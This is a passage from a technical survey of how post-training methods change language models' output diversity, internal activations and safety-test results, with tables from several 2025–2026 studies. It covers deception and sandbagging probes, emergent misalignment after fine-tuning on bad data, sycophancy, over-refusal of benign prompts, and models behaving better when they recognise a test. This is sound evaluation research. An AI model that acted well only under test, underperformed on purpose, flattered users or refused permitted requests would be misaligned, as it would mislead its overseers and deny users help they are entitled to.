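Repeated attempts help only if they differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured their diversity in four ways:

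- **EAD** counts distinct word sequences and divides by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length.
- **SBERT distance** turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs.
- **NLI diversity** uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other.
- **The Vendi score** estimates the effective number of different answers from the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix.

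Suppose four answers form two pairs of identical answers, and the two pairs have unrelated meanings. Of the six possible pairings, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean SBERT distance is 0.67. The Vendi score is 2. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a related measure, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For these four answers, it is log 2, or 0.69.

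Diversity measures can change in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, the outputs of one line of Olmo 3 models became more varied in wording after post-training (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF reduced diversity among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Later work confirms that post-trained models are less diverse but does not attribute this to RLHF specifically. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Think was trained on reasoning from two teacher models, Instruct was trained on broader data, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows the change in SBERT distance as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

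| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same methods reduced diversity by different amounts on different data, and SFT had already narrowed the Think model's outputs, leaving little diversity for DPO to remove. The Instruct line started from the Think SFT model, so the two lines are not independent. The reinforcement learning was mostly RLVR without a KL penalty, so the results do not test Kirk et al.'s finding about learned rewards. RL-Zero kept its diversity but produced lower-quality outputs, with 50–61% accuracy on GSM8K against 93% for Think.

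Chen Yang's matched runs gave the opposite order. In 256 attempts per problem, the base model produced an average of 18.2 distinct final answers, the SFT model 8.6 and the GRPO models about 4. However, the SFT run used only 1,405 problems, compared with Olmo's 2.3 million examples, and diversity was measured by counting final answers rather than comparing meanings.

A model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes, which is an improvement, but also when it loses valid alternatives, which makes repeated attempts less useful. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instruction following.

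### The effect of temperature

Sampling temperature T changes diversity without further training. The model divides the logarithms of its token probabilities by T and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, so a lower temperature favours likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 have probabilities of 91% and 9% at T = 0.6.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The same temperature leaves different amounts of randomness in different models. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which took T = 0.9 on one set of competition problems. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explained only part of the gap. Raising the base model's temperature above 1 made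 its answers less coherent and lowered its score, so a comparison at a single high temperature could favour the trained model.

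## Diagnostics that read internal activations

Win rates and pass@k are computed from a model's output. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A diagnostic that reads activations can detect information that doesn't appear in the output. But post-training changes the activations, so the same measurement may mean something different afterward.

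### How an activation probe works

To build an activation probe that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts labelled safe or unsafe, runs them through a model and records the activations x at one layer. A logistic regression on these activations then yields weights w and an offset b, which give every new prompt a score:

s = w · x + b

A score above zero counts as unsafe. AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank unsafe prompts above safe ones, does not depend on the threshold.

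Transfer means applying w and b unchanged to another model's activations. The other model is usually a successor trained from the same base model, so that its layers and coordinates match.

Tuning can rotate the direction that separates the two classes without lowering the probe's AUROC much. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie 2 units apart along the probe's weights. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the normal distribution function. If tuning rotates the line between the centres by 30°, the gap along the probe's weights shrinks to 2 cos 30° = 1.73, and the AUROC falls only to 0.89. A rotation of 60° would lower it to 0.76.

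A fixed threshold is less robust to tuning than AUROC. If tuning moves every activation by one unit along the probe's weights, the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the prompts keep the same order. But with a threshold midway between the original centres, the share of safe prompts flagged rises from 16% to 50%. The probe's scores would lack measurement invariance, since equally harmful prompts would score higher in the tuned model.

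A probe may also just be detecting alarming words. It would then transfer to any model that encodes those words similarly, and its success would be weak evidence of how the model represents harm. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the text alone.

### Transfer to distilled and chat models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by SFT on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model, and an instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's own developer. The study measured the rotation, the change in accuracy and the performance of a text-only classifier.

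The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and tested each probe on prompt types left out of its training.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change | Chat: rotation |
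|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Rotations of 17° to 35° came with AUROC changes of only −0.011 to +0.027, and the angle did not predict the change. The results are stronger evidence against a large loss than against a small one. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

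Distillation also rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built these controls from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the class separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the rotation angles predict (their cosines are 0.82 to 0.86). Part of the rotation may therefore lie in directions that the probe's weights ignore, although Tsatsos treats this as exploratory.

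Probes trained on the successors themselves did better than the transferred ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC. A shared probe can therefore understate how well a tuned model separates safe from unsafe prompts, even if its AUROC on that model matches the base model's.

On XSTest, the probes clearly used more than wording, since the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of only 0.728. Their lead shrank on OR-Bench, an independent set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on this set, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. Moving from a base model to its successor changed the probes' scores by −0.015 to +0.053, so changing the test set lowered them far more than changing the model did.

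With the threshold at zero, the base models' probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were evidently responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUROC had barely changed. The most likely reason is a shift in scores like the one in the example above. An evaluator who compared flag rates might wrongly conclude that distillation had made the models confuse harmless requests with dangerous ones.

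A preliminary run included checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. The base models' probes transferred almost perfectly to these checkpoints, with AUROC changing by at most 0.002. But training had barely changed the activations, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos therefore excluded the checkpoints, because they could not show whether a probe still works once activations have changed. Ranking training methods by probe transfer would put reinforcement learning first here only because it changed the activations so little.

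### Where fixed probes lose accuracy

Other fine-tuning experiments had less favourable results. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then updated the models using quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. After quantization alone, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the tests. After the various forms of LoRA fine-tuning, it fell by at least that much in 43–54% of the tests.

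The losses depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, a loss of this size occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% of tests of probes for harmful prompts, and 8% of tests of probes trained on XSTest.

In most cases the information was still in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan could often repair the old probes without new labels, too, by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, all 111 probes that needed repair recovered at least half of their lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. So when a fixed probe loses accuracy, that is only weak evidence that a training method has removed the information from the model.

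The two studies agree where they overlap most closely, since Duan's XSTest probes had a median loss of only 0.005. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear losses for ordinary probes after fine-tuning for refusal, in tests that included XSTest. A probe that transfers well after one kind of tuning may therefore not transfer well after another, even on the same prompts.

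How well a probe transfers between models also depends on which token it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study measured accuracy in d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, which is 2 in the earlier example. Probes that read the tokens of the text itself lost on average at most 0.15 when moved between the base and post-trained models. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Duan read only the last token of each prompt, which may help explain the larger losses in that study.

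Wording can also contribute substantially to a probe's accuracy. In Laubrock's study, classifiers based on word frequencies separated human and AI texts at least as well as the probes did. Probes trained on newspaper articles tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Such probes can therefore transfer well between models without detecting authorship in general.

Deception probes have the same weakness even when the model stays fixed. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.61 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 main directions of variation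 in the role-play data, so those directions contained the information needed to detect deception in the target datasets. The original probe apparently relied on surface features of the role-play.

On-policy comparisons are complicated because an SFT model and a DPO model will differ in both their activations and the text the probe is applied to. Running both models on the same stored text removes the difference in text, although that text may be unlike what either model would write.

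### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which internal features of a base model survive post-training. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with an SFT model trained on the Tülu 3 data, and reports similar tests on other model families.

| Property | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
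| Factual knowledge | Layers and tokens that influence a true-or-false answer | Nearly the same places |
| Truthfulness | Average activation for true statements minus that for false ones | Similar directions; base probe transferred |
| Refusal | Average activation for harmful prompts minus that for harmless ones | Different directions; base direction transferred poorly |
| Confidence | "Entropy neurons", which sharpen or flatten the next-token probabilities | Largely the same neurons |

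Du and colleagues located knowledge by running a false statement through the model with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from a true statement, then measuring how far the answer moved towards "true". Maps of the influential locations in the base and tuned Llama models had correlations of at least 0.979, though individual locations differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations copied from a base model into a tuned one nearly always had the expected effect, while copying from tuned to base often failed. The tuned models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones.

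The truthfulness direction carried over well from the base models to the tuned ones. Du and colleagues trained each probe on five datasets of simple statements and tested it on a sixth. On the tuned Llama models, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the tuned model's own probe.

Negated statements complicate this result. Laubrock trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on negated statements in the same model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements as true, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After SFT, d′ rose to +0.69 and +3.05. The base models' probes had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not".

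Probes trained directly on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both base models and in their final tuned versions. Yet the Apertus base model's own answers had a d′ of −0.88, which SFT raised to 4.54, the highest measurable value. These probes would score the two versions of Apertus as equal, although only the tuned one answered correctly, because activation probes can show what information is available but not whether the model uses it.

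Refusal directions changed much more than truthfulness directions in Du and colleagues' study. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models, and it was only weakly tied to refusal in the Instruct model. Harmfulness probes did transfer successfully in Tsatsos's study, but recognising a harmful request is different from refusing it. Tsatsos also compared directions at the same layer and tokens, whereas Du and colleagues searched for the layer and token where the direction had the strongest effect. If the layer or token differed between models, that alone would lower the similarity.

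Du and colleagues examined ten entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and found that most were the same across models. This rules out only one explanation of why tuning changes confidence, namely a change in these neurons. The cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the activations that reach them.

These comparisons use finished models, so we can learn little from them about individual training methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO. They then measured each model's refusal direction on the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

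In all three families, each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the parts of the network contributing most to refusal depended on both the method and the base model. A refusal probe trained on an SFT model could therefore work less well on a model trained by another method, even if both models refuse equally often, but the study did not test this.

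The experiment does not fully isolate the training objective. Both SFT versions used the same 20,000 prompts, but ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The two SFT versions were still further apart than plain SFT and ORPO, which different prompts cannot explain. The added reasoning text might explain it, since it changes what the model is about to write when the researchers read its activations. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the random seed fixed, so the study does not show how much the direction would vary between repeated runs of one method.

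### Crosscoders

An activation probe can find only the property that a researcher has labelled. A crosscoder looks for differences between two models without labels. It is a small network trained on the activations that both models, such as a base model and its chat version, produce for the same text. From these it learns one dictionary of features for the two models. Each feature j has a strength f_j(x) that the models share, and a separate direction d_j in each model:

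h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,chat + b_chat

Here h is a model's activation and b is a constant. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, which encourages each to represent a recognisable concept. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers summarise this by comparing the two lengths:

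Δ_j = ½ · [ 1 + ( ‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖ ) / max( ‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖ ) ]

A value of 0 means base-only, 0.5 means equal lengths and 1 means chat-only.

The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active features low, adding f_j(x) · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) to the loss for each feature j. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this penalty can make shared features look unique to the chat model.

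They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, so that Δ should be 0.8. With f = 1 and a penalty weight of 0.8, training sets each length d to minimise (a − d)² + 0.8d, where a is the true strength. The best length is a − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction a length of zero, so Δ becomes 1 and the feature looks chat-only.

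The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more features for the base model. The L1 penalty does not discourage this, because it is the same for one feature with a direction in both models as for two features with a direction in one model each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

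To detect these errors, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ_x ‖ β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h_base(x) ‖²

A similar fit to the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near zero for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model and near one for a feature equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.67/1.67 = 0.4, the feature's true relative strength. Minder and colleagues then repeated the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and on the remaining error. If the feature appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage, and if it appears in the reconstruction, other features represent it, which indicates decoupling.

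Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features. In each batch of inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest feature activations, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a direction's length towards zero, and splitting a shared concept uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one.

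Minder and colleagues tested the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, with an average of 100 active features per input. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the latent-scaling check. BatchTopK labelled fewer, and most of them passed. The number of chat-only features depends on how the crosscoder was trained, so a higher count for one post-trained model than another does not by itself show that its training method created more concepts.

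They also tested whether the features affected behaviour by adding the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the higher-Δ half reduced the divergence near the start of the answer by 50%, and the lower-Δ half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-Δ half did no better than the lower-Δ half, although latent scaling could still identify the important features.

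The features that passed include ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. This fits Laubrock's finding that probes lose more accuracy at the end of the prompt than on the text itself. The experiments do not show how many of these concepts chat training created, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now responds to different text.

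## Behavioural tests of safety and honesty

Behavioural tests measure how a model responds to requests, such as how often it refuses, goes along with a user's mistaken belief or writes something harmful. The resulting rates and averages are harder to compare across training methods than they look, because they depend on choices evaluators make before counting, including which direction of change counts as worse and which answers belong in the denominator.

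### Scoring sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or flattery of them. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophancy changed when they trained models to share a demographic group's opinions. They used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. For each of the 52 model-group pairs, they trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with DPO.

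The training data came from Pew opinion surveys. The researchers turned each survey question into a casual request for the assistant's view, and a language model wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The preferred reply supported the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply supported a different one. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, while DPO trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

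To test social sycophancy, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were at fault. Other Reddit users had judged these posters to be at fault. An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on three measures, with higher ratings meaning more sycophancy. The table shows how often the rating on each measure was lower than the starting model's.

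| Measure | What it rates | Fell after SFT | Fell after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | How strongly the response affirms the author | 81% | 46% |
| Indirectness | How far it hedges | 100% | 48% |
| Framing | How fully it accepts the author's account | 6% | 65% |

A signed score subtracts the starting model's rating from the tuned model's, and lower is better. It favours SFT on the social measures, because SFT lowered validation in most cases and cut indirectness by more than a point. A magnitude score ignores the sign and treats any change as a fault, so it favours DPO, which stayed close to the starting models. For example, if validation starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.2 after SFT and 2.9 after DPO, SFT does better on the signed score (−0.8 against −0.1) and DPO does better on the magnitude score (0.1 against 0.8).

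Neither rule measures which model treats the user better. The magnitude score would penalise a model for validating less, even when the post's author is at fault and less validation may well be an improvement. The signed score would keep rewarding a model for becoming colder until it reached the bottom of the scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the social shifts without calling them good or bad. Ranking the methods would require a score with a target, such as people's ratings of how much validation each post deserves.

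The training replies probably explain much of the difference. The researchers had asked for replies that took a side without hedging, and SFT copies that directness. In DPO, both replies in a pair were equally direct, so the loss did little to reinforce directness. SFT also had twice DPO's learning rate, and the researchers trained each copy only once.

Factual questions have a clearer direction of harm. Zhao and colleagues asked 1,002 questions without a hint, then repeated them with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer, doubting it or suggesting a wrong one. Harmful sycophancy, H, is the average loss of accuracy in the two misleading conditions. Net sycophancy is the average change in accuracy over all three conditions. If G is the gain from a correct hint, then

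net = (G − 2H) / 3

| Model | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, DPO | Net, SFT | Net, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

DPO has the lowest harmful sycophancy for three of the four models, and SFT has the lowest net sycophancy for three of the four. The net score is a poor basis for choosing because it subtracts harmful sycophancy (H), so losing more accuracy to misleading hints can lower it, as the Olmo 3 figures show.

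DPO also matched the target group's opinions better than SFT in 83% of the pairs. But the researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities of stored replies, which is close to DPO's training objective, so the advantage might be smaller in opinions the models wrote themselves.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test containing only harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) therefore measures refusals on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign Arabic prompts. Five models fine-tuned only on refusals were all refusing more than 80% of the benign prompts within 30 training steps.

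They then used SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, followed by DPO. The table omits the fifth model, for which they had no direct DPO measurement.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, SFT → DPO | Benign prompts refused, SFT → DPO | d′, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% | 2.23 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% | 2.33 → 2.35 |
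| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% | 2.21 → 2.00 |
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% | 2.40 → 2.16 |

Judged only on harmful prompts, DPO made Llama safer and the other three models less safe. The last column separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from its general readiness to refuse. With H and B as the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts, and Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

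d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(B)

If a model's inclination to refuse follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of prompt, d′ is the distance between the two averages. It stays the same if the model's inclination to refuse rises equally for both kinds. By this measure, DPO barely changed how well Llama and Qwen2.5 7B distinguished the prompts, though it made Llama more likely to refuse and Qwen2.5 7B less likely. The other two models became somewhat worse at telling the prompts apart.

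Llama's extra refusals could be a problem in use. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful and the refusal rates matched those in the test, the DPO version would refuse three or four more harmful requests than the SFT version, and about 920 more benign ones. That might be acceptable for a moderation service, but probably not for a general assistant.

Developers can also move a model along this trade-off without changing the training method. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes safety SFT as minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

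L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_benign

A larger α puts more weight on refusing harmful requests and may make the model less useful. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that SFT's results on this trade-off depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of computation. One SFT model and one DPO model therefore show only one point on each method's trade-off curve. Comparing the methods over a range of settings shows whether one refuses more harmful requests while refusing benign requests at the same rate.

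Refusal rates also don't measure what the responses contain. In the Arabic study, human annotators examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, and judged 25 of them harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. In experiments with Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that adding DPO after SFT reduced false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But users received worse explanations, as 94–95% of the DPO models' refusals were of low linguistic quality.

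### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of this effect, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.

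AI judges score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. EMERGE counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses an alignment score below 50 and discards answers with coherence below 30. An answer with an alignment score of 40 and a coherence score of 60 is misaligned in *Inoculation Prompting* but not in EMERGE. Within EMERGE, changing the thresholds hardly affected the ranking of the eight starting models, so the choice of thresholds matters mainly when comparing rates from different papers.

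Studies also differ in whether they count incoherent answers in the denominator. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice and found 56 misaligned answers out of 144, or 39%. Only 109 of the answers were coherent, so a study that excluded the incoherent ones would report 51%. A training method that makes a model less coherent can therefore lower its misalignment rate if incoherent answers are counted and raise it if they are excluded.

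The treatment of refusals also affects the measured rate. EMERGE includes them in the denominator for dangerous requests, where refusing is the right response, but excludes them for factual questions, where a refusal gives the judge nothing to check. If a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 40 are refusals and 15 are misaligned, its misalignment rate is 15% with refusals included and 25% without them.

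EMERGE reports changes from the starting model as a share of the possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

On deception, Qwen3-8B started at 56% and rose by an average of 17.8 percentage points, while Gemma-4-31B started at 70% and rose by 12.3. Gemma's Δ is still higher, at 0.425 against Qwen's 0.408. Domingues and colleagues publish both the point increases and Δ, so readers can see when the ranking depends on the formula.

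Most earlier studies summarised emergent misalignment as a single rate on a few open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that the rate on the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not show which behaviours had changed. Across 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what sampling alone would produce. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

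All 104 models went through SFT, so EMERGE does not yet compare training methods. As controls for 12 of the datasets, EMERGE also includes models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers. On the four behaviours judged against a reference answer, the bad examples raised Δ by 0.261 on average, while the good ones lowered it by 0.023. A comparison of SFT and DPO would need a similar control for each method, to separate the effect of harmful examples from that of further training.

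### Written answers and answer probabilities

EMERGE's software can also test for misalignment without a judge, by checking whether a model gives a misaligned answer a higher probability than an aligned one. It has three such modes:

- **A/B choice** presents both answers as lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters.
- **Sequence** compares the average log-probability per token of the two full answers.
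- **Pivotal token** supplies the start of an answer and compares the next tokens that would lead to the aligned and misaligned versions.

Domingues and colleagues published results only for free-form answers, so their study can't show whether the modes agree. Haseeb and Tahir used both free-form answers and a version of the sequence test. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their preference score is the misaligned answer's average log-probability per token minus the aligned answer's.

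| Test | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned written answers, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Change in preference score, 50 pairs | +0.448 | +0.470 | +0.412 |
| Misaligned written answers, 9 other prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference score, same 9 prompts | −0.009 | +0.013 | −0.022 |

The finance model is the most misaligned on every test, but the order of the other two depends on the test. The sports model wrote misaligned answers slightly more often than the medical model, while the medical model had higher preference scores. This is weak evidence that the tests really disagree. The two models differ by only seven answers out of 1,344 on the larger set of prompts, and their preference scores changed equally on ten further pairs. The medical model also wrote both answers in every pair, which may have raised its scores.

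The levels differ more clearly than the rankings. On the nine prompts, the medical and sports models gave the aligned answer a slightly higher average probability per token, but about 40% of what they wrote was misaligned. As with ranking accuracy, the probability of one stored answer is weak evidence of what else a model writes.

Instruction tuning may widen the gap between the two kinds of test. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) found that most models gave nearly equal perplexity to their first and second choices, even though prompting produced definite answers. The paper suggests that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to turn weak preferences into decisions. If so, tuning could change a model's written answers considerably without changing its probabilities much.

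Probability tests take little compute and avoid the biases of AI judges, but they favour some training methods over others. Training with DPO on similar pairs would directly improve a model's score. A method could also make a model's answers safer but its score on fixed pairs worse, just as Tang and colleagues' online policies wrote better answers but did worse on fixed pairs. Free-form answers are therefore a more reliable basis for comparing methods, while probabilities are better suited to following one method during training.

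### When a model recognises a test

All these rates are useful only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can undermine that assumption. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts, misbehaves at rate m₁ on those and at rate m₀ on the rest. The measured rate is

a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₀

In a hypothetical comparison, Model 1 never recognises a test and misbehaves on 5% of prompts. Model 2 recognises half the prompts as tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 10% of the others. Both score 5%, yet Model 2 misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use, where neither model treats prompts as tests. If one training method makes models better at recognising tests, models with equal scores could therefore differ in how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

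In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured evaluation awareness at four stages of Olmo 3's training: the base model, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model (Think). They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. An AI judge looked for signs that the model thought it was in a test, from weak or ambiguous hints to explicit statements.

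| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that models mention tests more often after SFT, but the whole increase comes from weak or ambiguous signs. Explicit statements were most common in the base models. The counts are tiny, at most 16 answers out of 3,000. The rise from DPO to Think appears at both sizes but is much larger in the 32-billion-parameter model. Think may have more opportunities to mention a test because it writes out its reasoning.

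The stages also build on one another, so the DPO row shows the effect of SFT and DPO together. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing several training paths, including SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. The same design would help show which stage changes evaluation awareness.

A model's statements about being tested may not match its internal representations. Heidari and colleagues built activation probes from pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The probes separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better after SFT than in the base models, and the separation changed little after that. But a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The rank correlation was at most 0.19 in the six models studied, close to the result for random directions.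 Removing the answers that mention a test would therefore not reliably leave only those in which the model represented the prompt as an ordinary conversation.

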